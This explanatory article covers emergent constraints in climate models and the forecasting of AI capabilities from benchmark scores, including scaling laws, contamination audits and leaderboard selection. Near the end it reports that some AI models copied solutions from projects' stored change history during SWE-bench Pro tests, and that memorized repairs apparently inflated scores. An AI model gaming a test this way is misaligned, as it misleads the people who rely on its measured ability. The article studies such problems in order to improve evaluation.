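Thackeray and colleagues also retested a constraint on the corresponding feedback from melting sea ice. It held in CMIP6 but was slightly weaker, which they link in the slides to larger errors in simulated ice thickness. The constraint dates from 2019, so modellers had little time to respond to it. The spread among the CMIP6 models was also slightly larger, according to the slides, whereas tuning to the predictor should have made it smaller. A modest weakening from one generation of models to the next is therefore not enough to show tuning.

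### Explaining a lost correlation

Several constraints have weakened or vanished in newer archives. Nowack and Watson-Parris (2025), in *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful*, take this as a sign that the original relations were probably overconfident or coincidental. That is plausible for many of the constraints on ECS, but it would be a mistake to conclude this about a constraint if modellers had since tuned their models to its predictor.

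In the worked example, separate-process tuning removed the correlation even though p still drove Y in every model. Researchers can't use models tuned this way to confirm or refute the old relation and need models that still differ in X to test it.

Supporters of a constraint could use this argument to blame every failure on tuning, even if the constraint is bad, so they need evidence that tuning took place. The spreads and the slope provide some, because different causes change them in different ways. For example, a new process that affects only the future increases the spread of Y but doesn't change the spread of the predictor or the slope. If such a process doubled the variance of Y in the worked example, the correlation would fall from 0.80 to 0.57, but the slope would stay at 0.64.

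| Cause of the weaker correlation | Spread of X | Slope | Spread of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance correlation in the old set | Same | Falls towards zero | Same |
| New process that affects only Y | Same | Same | Larger |
| Shared-process tuning | Smaller | Similar or steeper | Usually smaller |
| Separate-process tuning, close match | Smaller | Falls to zero | Same |

The entry for shared-process tuning is qualified with "usually" because such tuning can backfire. If most of the differences in X came from q, developers who corrected them through p would add more error to p than they removed, and the forecasts would spread apart. The wider range of ECS in CMIP6 therefore does not rule out tuning. But new cloud physics explains the wider range more directly, and Zelinka and co-workers located much of the change in a particular region.

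Another sign of tuning is that models cluster near the observed value of X. If the correlation in the old set arose by chance, there would be no reason to expect this. Better physics can also bring models closer to the observation, even if nobody tuned them to match it. To separate the two, a researcher could compare modelling groups that used X as a target with groups that didn't. If only the first groups' models had moved close to the observation, tuning would be the likely reason.

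Experiments would provide stronger evidence. A group could undo the adjustment that matched X to observations and see whether Y also changes. If several groups' models then returned to the old line relating X to Y, the relation would have survived the tuning. If they still showed no relation, chance would be a better explanation than tuning. To test whether new physics is responsible, a group could put its old cloud scheme back into the new model and compare the two versions.

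### Safeguards and their costs

These comparisons would be much easier if researchers knew what each modeling group had tuned to. Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues argued in 2017 for more transparency about tuning, and publishing a list of targets would take a group little more than the time needed to write it. The list would miss informal decisions, such as dropping a new scheme because the model's sensitivity looked wrong. Even a complete list has limited value in a small archive. If 30 models were divided evenly into tuned and untuned, with true correlations of 0.27 and 0.80, the difference between the two correlations would be only about twice its standard error.

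Groups could also agree not to tune to certain observations, so that those observations remain a fair check on the models. Machine-learning researchers similarly test a system on data they kept out of its training. Nowack and Watson-Parris compare tuning a climate model to past temperature trends with overfitting. The model looks skilful on the record its developers used, but may be less informative about a changed climate.

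The drawback is that groups would knowingly leave errors in their models. For snow albedo, this could make projections for the northern continents less accurate, the opposite of what Hall and Qu wanted. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because developers already know the observations and could match the reserved quantity indirectly by tuning to a related one. It would work best for new kinds of measurement that nobody has been able to use yet.

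Each group could also submit several acceptable versions of its model, like those that Hourdin, Ferster and colleagues found for the Paris model. Researchers could then see how much Y varies when X already matches. Williamson and colleagues suggest a more ambitious "super-ensemble" that would combine perturbed parameter ensembles from many models, perhaps with emulators estimating the results of versions that nobody had run. The main obstacle is computing time. The Paris team simulated 400 years with a full ocean for each of its four versions. If 30 groups did this, they would have to simulate 48,000 years, compared with 12,000 for one version each. Researchers would also have to avoid treating four versions of one model as four independent models.

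Keeping untuned versions of the models would let researchers fit the original line between the predictor and the response. Storing the code and parameter values is easy, but an untuned model may be too far out of radiation balance to run with an ocean. Researchers would then have only short runs of the atmosphere alone, which give a cruder estimate of the response. It may also be unclear which version counts as untuned, since developers keep changing the code while they adjust parameters.

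Researchers can also rely less on differences between models. Nowack and Watson-Parris recommend controlling factor analysis, which learns a relation from changes over time within each model. They describe how Ceppi and Nowack used it in 2021 to study cloud feedback. For each location, the method predicts the clouds' monthly effect on radiation from the surrounding pattern of surface temperature and the stability of the lower atmosphere. Ceppi and Nowack fitted this relation to each model's simulation of the past, applied it to the conditions the same model simulates after carbon dioxide quadruples, and compared the prediction with the model's actual cloud feedback. Across the models, predicted and actual feedback correlated at 0.87. They then replaced the coefficients fitted to the models with coefficients fitted to observations.

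Because each model supplies many months of data, the relation doesn't vanish when the models become more alike. The comparison with the simulated future should also reveal when a model simulates today's clouds correctly for a reason that fails in a warmer climate. But researchers still have to choose the right predictors, and the method does not reduce how much the models differ in those predictors, such as the future pattern of surface temperature.

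### Automatic tuning

Tuning by algorithm could make the loss of a constraint more likely, but it would also make the cause easier to trace. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025) tuned the atmosphere model ICON-A this way in *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model*. They had replaced its formula for cloud cover with an equation that software had derived from much more detailed simulations. The altered model at first matched the observed radiation poorly. An optimizer then adjusted 24 parameters, starting with two-day simulations and moving on to runs of seven, 30 and finally 365 days.

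At every stage, a score measured how far global quantities such as the radiation balance, rainfall and cloud water were from their observed ranges. The team widened the ranges for the short runs, in which weather affects the averages more. People chose the targets and the parameters, and the algorithm carried out the rest of the tuning.

The risk is that matching observations becomes quick enough for a group to tune to many targets instead of a handful, including the predictors of published constraints. If other groups gave similar optimizers the same satellite data, their models would come to agree on those quantities, whether or not their projections of the future agreed. Grundner and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives up estimates of parameter uncertainty to gain speed. It produces one tuned model rather than a range of acceptable ones.

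However, the procedure specifies the targets, the ranges and the order of the steps, so another team could remove one target, rerun the optimizer and see whether the forecast changes. Such a test is hardly possible for a manual tuning that involved years of small decisions.

Grundner and colleagues' new model reduced the error in cloud cover over the Southern Ocean by about 75 percent. Volodin's constraint uses the difference in cloud cover between the tropics and the southern mid-latitudes, so if many groups made similar improvements, the models might come to agree on this difference and its correlation with ECS might disappear. A later researcher would need to know whether tuning or better physics was responsible. For ICON-A the answer is fairly clear, because the team also ran the optimizer on the model with its old cloud formula. The resulting map of cloud errors looked almost the same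 as the manually tuned model's, so most of the improvement came from the new equation.

The team also ran the tuned model over an ocean 4 °C warmer and found that changes in clouds added 0.53 watts per square metre of heating per degree. Repeating this 20-year test with parameter values from earlier stages of the tuning would show how much the optimizer changed the response to warming as it fitted the model to the present climate.

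## Forecasting AI capabilities from benchmark scores

AI forecasters also fit relations across many existing models, usually with a set of benchmark scores as the predictor. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, for example, has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, GSM8K has math word problems, and HumanEval has programming exercises. Running a language model on these tests is fairly cheap, and public leaderboards list results for hundreds of models.

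The abilities that people most want to forecast are harder to test. Testing an agent, a language model that completes a task by taking actions over many rounds, requires a working environment. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. If scores on benchmarks that are easy to run have a stable relation to performance on a task that is harder to test, a forecaster can fit that relation to models tested on both and use it to predict how models tested only on the benchmarks would perform on the task.

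### Why training compute is not enough

An older approach predicts performance from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training requires. Researchers commonly estimate it as

C ≈ 6·N·D

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. Llama 2 7B has 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* examined this approach with 36 model sizes from 11 architectures. Overall performance followed an S-shaped curve as compute increased, and was moderately predictable.

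Compute is less useful for comparing developers, because some use it much more efficiently than others. Falcon 180B and Llama 2 70B both score about 70 percent on MMLU, but Falcon used 4.5 times as much compute. BLOOM used 17 times as much as the small model Phi-2, but scored 31 percent to Phi-2's 58. For proprietary models such as GPT-4, developers often don't publish the compute.

### From scores to a forecast

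*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced a way to predict performance on a task without training new models. An observational scaling law is a relation, fitted across existing models from many developers, that predicts task performance from standard benchmark scores.

They began with a table of 77 models' scores on eight benchmarks. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes that share a training recipe. All were base models, which have not yet had the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Besides MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, the benchmarks were ARC-C, HellaSwag and Winogrande for commonsense reasoning, TruthfulQA for truthfulness, and XWinograd for ability in several languages.

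The eight scores tend to rise and fall together, so Ruan and colleagues compressed them with principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across models, then the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. These sums are called components. The first explained nearly 80 percent of the variance, and the top three together explained about 97 percent. The team interpreted the first component as general capability because it is a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming.

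Three formulas connect these components to compute and to the target task:

S = W·B

S ≈ e_f·log(C) + k_f

logit(Y) ≈ β·S + α

B is a model's list of benchmark scores, W contains the weights from the component analysis, and S is the resulting list of three capabilities. In the middle formula, e_f and k_f describe how efficiently family f turns compute into capability. Within each family, the leading component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (r² above 0.9). In the last formula, Y is the score on the target task, between 0 and 1, and logit(Y) is the natural logarithm of Y/(1 − Y). The logit makes the forecast an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1.

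Since S is itself a weighted sum of scores, the fitted law reduces to a single weighted sum. For AgentBench, a collection of agent tasks, Ruan and colleagues used models with instruction training and seven benchmarks, and obtained

logit(Y′) = 2.34·MMLU + 0.82·ARC-C + 0.32·HellaSwag + 0.54·Winogrande + 0.60·TruthfulQA − 0.42·GSM8K + 2.63·HumanEval − 6.37

where Y′ is the AgentBench score after a small correction for the lowest possible score. Entering GPT-4's results gives a forecast of about 0.38. In the fitted relation, a Llama 2 chat model would need roughly 10²⁶ operations to reach the same level, about 120 times the compute of the largest Llama 2.

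GPT-4 is a fair test because the team fitted the law without the top tenth of models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The mean squared error on the held-out models was about 0.0002, so a typical forecast was off by about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. On AgentBoard, another collection of agent tasks, the typical error was 0.06. These errors are impressively small for a formula fitted to much weaker models, but they come from very few held-out models. When the team held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

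The tests with base models are larger. Ruan and colleagues fitted the relation to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and forecast the other 30. On a task that requires unscrambling words, forecasts from compute alone missed by about 0.11, and forecasts from benchmark scores missed by about half that. They also published their formulas before newer models came out, then checked them on 20 models released in the following months. These forecasts were reasonable and more accurate than forecasts from compute, although those for mathematics problems answered without step-by-step reasoning were slightly off.

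Twelve models that the team picked to cover a wide range of capabilities gave nearly the same curves as all 47, while random selections gave much worse forecasts. Like an emergent constraint, the method needs models that differ in their predictor values.

### The same score from different developers

Only e_f and k_f depend on the family. The weights in W, β and α are the same for every family, so two models with identical benchmark scores get identical forecasts, whoever made them. The method therefore allows developers to differ in how much compute they need to reach a given score, but assumes that the same score indicates the same underlying ability for all of them.

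A single benchmark doesn't satisfy this assumption. Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B score almost the same on Winogrande, a test of everyday language understanding, with 73 and 74 percent. But on XWinograd, which includes other languages, Llama scores 75 percent and Phi-2 only 53, when guessing would score about 50. Using several benchmarks and more than one component helps, but the forecast can only account for differences that show up in at least one of the benchmarks.

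The AgentBench formula shows how large the resulting error could be. Suppose a developer's training data contain exercises much like those in HumanEval, and this raises the model's score by 10 percentage points without making it a better agent. For a model near GPT-4's level, the forecast rises from 0.38 to about 0.44. This increase is four times the typical error in the original test.

A 10-point advantage shared by every model would not affect the forecasts, because a lower constant in the fitted formula would cancel it. The advantage distorts the forecasts when it differs between developers or grows after forecasters fit the formula. Ruan and colleagues list leaked benchmark data and differences between models of the same family among the factors their assumptions leave out.

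Even without leaks, developers' scores may not be strictly comparable. Ruan and colleagues used leaderboards and standard testing software for the open models. They could not run most of those tests the same way on GPT-4 and Claude, so they took all the figures except HumanEval from the developers' publications. The forecast for GPT-4 was still good, which suggests that this did little harm in that one case.

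### Allowing for differences between families

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) later modelled the differences between families more formally in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They used 285 models from 170 families and 12 benchmarks from the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. They assigned instruction-trained models to a different family from their base models because the effect of instruction training is hard to predict.

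Their framework gives each model a list of abilities, A, which it estimates from the model's size, its training data and its family:

A = a_f + M·x

expected score = g + (1 − g)/(1 + exp(−(w·A + d)))

The vector x contains the logarithms of the model's size and number of training tokens, together with their product, and M gives their effects on each ability. The term a_f is the family's own advantage or disadvantage. For each benchmark, w describes which abilities it tests, d sets how easy it is, and g is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 on questions with four options. Actual scores vary randomly around the expected score.

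Cai and colleagues compared versions with one to 12 abilities, using a criterion that rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters. The fit improved sharply up to three abilities and levelled off after four, so they kept four, which they linked to mathematics, instruction following, commonsense reasoning and logical reasoning. Mathematical ability depended more on the amount of training data, and commonsense reasoning more on model size. The family term also gave sensible results, with the chat versions of the Yi-1.5 models clearly better than the base versions at following instructions and hardly different in the other abilities.

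To test the forecasts, the researchers left out larger models such as Qwen2 72B and Llama 3 70B, fitted the framework to the rest, and calculated intervals that should contain the left-out models' true scores 95 percent of the time. Nearly all the intervals contained the true score. Most were narrow, and the main exceptions were on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. Earlier methods gave only a single predicted score, so the intervals are an improvement for anyone who has to act on a forecast.

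But the framework only partly relaxes the assumption about developers. It uses the same w and d for every family, although it lets a family have more or less ability than its size would suggest. If one developer's models do unusually well on a benchmark because of leaked questions, the framework can only treat this as extra ability or random variation. The test might not expose the mistake, because the fitted data included smaller models from the same families as the held-out ones. If a family's small and large models all have inflated scores, the framework may predict the large models' scores correctly and still overestimate what those models can do.

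### Separating ability from other causes of a score

Social scientists have long studied this problem. A psychological test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, applies the idea to language models. For example, two mathematics benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a history quiz. If they don't, there is little evidence that they measure mathematical ability in particular.

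The standard tool is the latent factor model,

x = L·f + e

where x is a list of observed scores, f is a shorter list of abilities, L says how strongly each score depends on each ability, and e is error. Principal component analysis has no such error term. When all the components are kept, they reproduce the scores exactly, and the leading ones can include quirks of particular benchmarks. Kearns argues that this makes the capabilities in observational scaling laws hard to interpret and too closely fitted to the benchmarks that produced them.

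Factor models have a different weakness, according to the thesis. They ignore model size, which affects almost every score, so a factor interpreted as an ability may largely reflect size. Kearns therefore combined the two approaches in a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, with some error. He fitted this model and both older methods to a large sample of Open LLM Leaderboard results and compared them, partly by how well they predicted scores on tasks left out of the fit.

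The combined model fit the data better than the factor model on measures that penalize complexity, and it did not need a dominant factor that seemed to represent the AI models' size. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than observational scaling laws did. This supports separating scores from abilities when making forecasts. The error term should help most with problems confined to a single benchmark, such as a faulty answer key. It should help less when a developer's training raises scores on a whole group of related benchmarks, because they would also rise together if the ability itself had improved.

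### How much one factor explains

If a single ability explained nearly all the differences between models, one number would be enough for forecasting, and the choice of benchmarks would matter little. The leading component in the original study explained nearly 80 percent of the variance, and Ruan and colleagues cite earlier work by Ilić in which a single factor explained 85 percent. Kearns describes a 2024 analysis of 591 models in which Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that explained 65.6 percent. Burnell and colleagues instead found three distinct factors across 29 models, though the sample was small and the fit was poor by the usual standards.

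These percentages depend heavily on which models the researchers include. The largest compute figure in Ruan and colleagues' table is nearly 50,000 times the smallest, and a large modern model will beat a tiny one at almost everything. Among models of similar size, one factor would probably explain less. The evidence that the general factor simply reflects size is mixed. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters explained only 25 percent of the variation in the general factor. In the smaller study, the logarithm of that number had a correlation of 0.70 with the leading factor, so it explained about half of the variation. Neither figure accounts for the amount of training data, so both probably understate the effect of scale.

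The four abilities in Cai and colleagues' framework are compatible with a strong common factor because they can be correlated, and several of the correlations between families' abilities were moderate to strong. A single number may therefore be adequate for ranking very different models, but it omits differences that matter for a particular task. The AgentBench formula weights MMLU and HumanEval much more heavily than HellaSwag.

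The Epoch Capabilities Index nevertheless combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI assumes that scores on each benchmark rise with capability along an S-shaped curve, whose position depends on the benchmark's difficulty and whose steepness also varies by benchmark. It estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a table of scores with many missing entries. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both, so the index can continue after older benchmarks become too easy. The index relies on the same assumption about developers, because each benchmark has one curve for all models.

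### Forecasting models that do not exist yet

An observational scaling law makes its predictions from a model's benchmark scores, so using one to forecast a future model requires forecasting its scores first. Within one model family, these scores can be predicted from compute. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) points out that this approach ignores improvements in methods between families and would therefore underestimate future performance.

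That study compared six forecasting methods on past data and chose one that starts from the release date. The method assumes that the Elo rating of the best available models, a score based on head-to-head comparisons, rises at a constant rate. It then uses an S-shaped curve to convert the rating into predicted performance on an agent benchmark. Such a forecast can fail if progress speeds up or slows down. Even if the rating forecast is accurate, the benchmark forecast can fail if developers find ways to raise ratings that help agent performance less than earlier improvements did.

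## What happens when developers optimize the scores

An observational scaling law gives two models with the same benchmark scores the same forecast, however their developers obtained those scores. A developer can raise a score by making the model more capable in general, training it on tasks like those in the benchmark, exposing it to the test questions, or choosing which version of the model or test setup to report. These methods differ in how much they improve the capability that the forecaster wants to predict.

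### Which gains carry over

Suppose a forecaster uses HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, to predict how well models perform as agents. A developer who trains a bigger model on more and better data will probably get a model that writes better code and is also a better agent. In the worked example, where X = p + q, this corresponds to raising p, which also drives the response, so the old line still forecasts well.

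Training a model on thousands of short exercises in the style of HumanEval may teach it to program, or may mostly teach it the format. The type of tuning also depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. The same training could be shared-process tuning for a forecast about other short programs, but almost entirely separate-process tuning for a forecast about large software projects.

Exposure means the training data contained the test questions or their answers. It raises q and very little else, because remembering the answer to one question hardly helps with others. Choosing which results to report doesn't change any model. If a developer tests ten versions and publishes only the best score, part of that version's lead may be real ability, but the rest is luck or a good fit to that one test.

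Gains from practice, exposure and selection do the most damage when they differ between developers, as in the worked example's case of uneven gains.

### Practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025, first posted in July 2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt estimated how much practice had raised the scores of an earlier generation of models. They call such practice "training on the test task" and do not regard it as cheating, since developers have good reasons to prepare a model for the tasks people will give it.

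The team tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models at November 2023, because technical reports from about that time began to describe relevant changes in training. Some developers had added instructions and answers to the pretraining data, and others had chosen their mixture of data by checking which one did best on benchmarks. To compare the two groups at equal compute, the team fitted

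A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θ·N + r

where A is accuracy, C is training compute, r is the accuracy from guessing, and c marks the compute below which models only guess. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The newer developers might have found better ways to use compute, or their models might have had more training on similar questions. Most of the training data were secret, so the team could not check directly. Instead, they gave all 56 models the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models' advantage was half a point on each test, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The older models had gained much more from the extra training, as one would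 expect if the newer ones had already had similar training.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also produced the advantage using only older models. When they gave the extra training to one of two copies of each model, the trained copies scored 9 points higher than the untrained ones on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. Giving both copies the extra training removed the lead.

Another experiment tested whether the newer models had memorized the questions or practiced the format. ARC and HellaSwag are usually scored by which possible answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. With this method, the newer models had no significant advantage. The team then listed the answers as options, as MMLU does, and asked the models to pick one. On the same questions, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorized questions should have helped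 in both formats, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple choice. This explanation also fits the reverse test, in which the newer models' lead on MMLU fell to less than a point when the team scored it by the most probable continuation.

This is close to separate-process tuning for a forecaster who treats MMLU as a measure of knowledge. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because a model trained on hundreds of thousands of worked problems may really be better at arithmetic, which benefits its users even if the developer was aiming at the benchmark. The experiment suggests that some extra training could give the older models most of the newer models' advantage in mathematics.

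If practice raised a model's scores by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K without improving its ability as an agent, the AgentBench formula in the previous section would give a forecast of about 0.40 instead of 0.38 for a model near GPT-4's level. The error is small partly because the formula's negative weight on GSM8K cancels about half of the increase from MMLU. A law with different weights could be much more sensitive.

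Practice on the test tasks distorts trends more severely. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much models released since November 2023 improved on the best earlier scores at each level of compute. After all the models were trained equally on the test tasks, the improvement was about a sixth as large on MMLU and a fifth as large on GSM8K. Someone extrapolating from the raw scores would have mistaken a one-time gain from practice for part of a continuing trend.

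Developers can also prepare a model for benchmarks during pretraining, without writing practice questions, by selecting text that resembles the benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a fast classifier to imitate the ranking, and by default keeps the top 10 percent of the text. An outsider who searched such data for copied test questions might find none, even though the developer used the benchmarks to select every document.

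### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can detect or forbid training on the test task. They compare it to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organizers didn't ban altitude training afterwards, and other athletes took it up. The corresponding remedy for language models is to give every model the same training on the task before testing it.

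In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026, first posted in July 2025), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tried this remedy on a larger scale. They trained 61 models from six families separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 trained models. They then compared how the benchmarks ranked the models before and after this training.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Before the training, the average τ was 0.52, which means two benchmarks agreed on about 76 percent of model pairs. Afterwards it was 0.76, or about 88 percent. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, had a τ of only 0.55 before the training, and it rose to 0.84.

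Observational scaling laws forecast from the principal components of models' scores. The leading component explained 70 percent of the variance in the untreated scores and 86 percent after equal training. Ruan and colleagues had interpreted the smaller components as specific abilities such as mathematics and programming. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt suggest that they may partly reflect which tasks each developer trained on. If so, a forecaster who weights those components heavily may be predicting performance on a new task from the developers' past choices of training data.

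The extra training seems to have revealed differences that already existed between the models, rather than making them more alike. The team's best evidence for this comes from perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better), which they measured on articles and discussions from 2025 that none of the models could have seen in training. For base models, the perplexity ranking before the extra training agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it, with an average τ of 0.78. For models with instruction training, the average was only 0.51. The team expected this because instruction training tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting general text.

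The choice of benchmarks may make the method look somewhat better than it is. The team left out six for anomalies during training, such as a failure to improve more than 20 percent of the models, and it used only models with up to 14 billion parameters. The procedure is also expensive, and many benchmarks no longer come with training data. Some companies don't let outsiders train their models, so the procedure is hardest to apply to the commercial models that forecasters care about most. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt reply that fewer benchmarks should be enough once the rankings agree.

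*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a variant that replaces the supervised training with reinforcement learning at test time. It brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA into similar agreement without any training data, but the evaluator still needs to be able to train the model.

Giving every model equal practice also changes what the test measures. The score then shows what a model could do after adaptation, which is useful to a company choosing a model to build on. A forecaster who wants to know how a model will perform as released still needs the ordinary score, which includes any real skill the model gained from its developer's own practice.

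### Exposure to the test questions

Researchers can test for exposure by writing new questions of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K with GSM1k, a benchmark of 1,205 word problems that people wrote without help from language models. No model could have seen these problems in training.

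The comparison is only fair if the two sets are equally hard, so the team at Scale AI, a data company, matched them on the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers. People asked to find the odd one out among four GSM8K problems and one new one succeeded 22 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20. In 15 minutes, a separate group solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. Two language models older than GSM8K also did about equally well on both, so harder problems are unlikely to explain a large drop in another model's score.

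The worst models scored 8 percent lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, the older test it was modeled on. Nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral families did better on the older test, but the leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no difference. The gap varied so much between families that a forecaster could not have corrected for it by subtracting the same amount from every model's score.

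Even the models whose accuracy dropped a lot could do arithmetic. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6 percent, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model over 25 times its size. Trusting Phi-2's GSM8K score would have led a forecaster to overestimate the model somewhat, but dismissing the score as memorization would have been a much bigger mistake.

Zhang, Da and colleagues also tested whether exposure to the test questions during training explained the drops. A model trained on a text usually assigns it a higher probability, so they measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions. The rank correlation between this probability and the drop in accuracy was 0.36. They also report the same figure as r², which would imply a much stronger relation. Memorization probably played some part, but there were clear exceptions. The Llemma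 models' training data included a few GSM8K problems, yet their accuracy barely dropped, while one of the models with the largest drops assigned the test questions a fairly low probability. The team suspects that some developers trained on similar problems or used the benchmark to decide which version of a model to keep.

Some little-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard did substantially worse on the new problems. This matters for forecasting research because both Kearns and Cai et al. fitted their forecasting models to results from this leaderboard. A collection of hundreds of public models will include some whose developers cared mostly about leaderboard rank.

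New questions of the same kind reveal whether a model has seen the original test questions, but not whether it has practiced that kind of question. Models scored at most 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the newer models in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues led older ones by 19 points on GSM8K at equal compute. The two studies tested different sets of models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the gain from practice carried over to new grade-school problems. GSM1k does not test whether the gain also carried over to harder mathematics or to work as an agent.

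Developers can also check their own training data for overlap with tests. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (October 2026), a paper about training agents, compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find exact copies, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This is a sensible safeguard against exposure to test items, but a training task can pass it and still be excellent practice for the test.

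### Contamination and faulty tests in SWE-bench

Errors in a test can also make it unreliable, regardless of how developers train their models. Both problems affected SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each task gives the model a description of a real problem in an open-source Python project and the code as it was before the fix. The model must change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. Forecasts of coding ability also matter for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities.

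In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks. The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the task description. In one task, the tests import a function by a name that the description doesn't give, so a correct repair that uses a different name fails.

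About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16 percent, are faulty. If these were all impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent, only 3 points above the best model. Scores this close to the ceiling cannot distinguish strong models from one another, whatever their developers have done, so forecasters have less spread in X to work with.

OpenAI separately audited models for contamination, meaning exposure to the tasks or their solutions. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. GPT-5 had the solutions during the questioning and might have revealed them, but OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for this. OpenAI did not publish an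 estimate of how much exposure had raised each model's score.

Training on a task's original repair helps a model more when the tests are faulty. The model may reproduce a function name that the tests require, while an equally good programmer who hasn't seen the repair will probably fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced the relevant parameter. Those 31 tasks account for 6 percentage points of its score, so exposure could plausibly have raised the score by about that much, though the model may have guessed some of the missing details.

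OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best scores had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automated review under human supervision judged 27 percent of the tasks to be broken, and a review by engineers judged 34 percent to be broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports another audit that found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable.

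This second audit examined faulty tasks rather than contamination, and some of the faults raise scores. If 30 percent of the tasks were broken, a model that failed all of those could score at most 70 percent. The best model scored 80 percent, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Tests that accept incomplete repairs could explain many of these passes, and lucky guesses or earlier exposure to the tasks could explain others.

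Models could also see the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history of changes. Searching the training data would not have revealed this copying, since the solutions were in the test environment.

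### Choosing what to report

Developers can also raise a published score by measuring several versions of a model and keeping the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site estimates each model's strength from the votes with the Bradley-Terry model,

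P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

where π_i and π_j are the strengths of the two models. It then converts the strengths to a points scale, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the votes. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. It counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period. It found none from academic laboratories.

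Picking the best score from several versions of a model biases the result upward even if the versions are identical, because each score depends partly on which questions and voters a version happens to get. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

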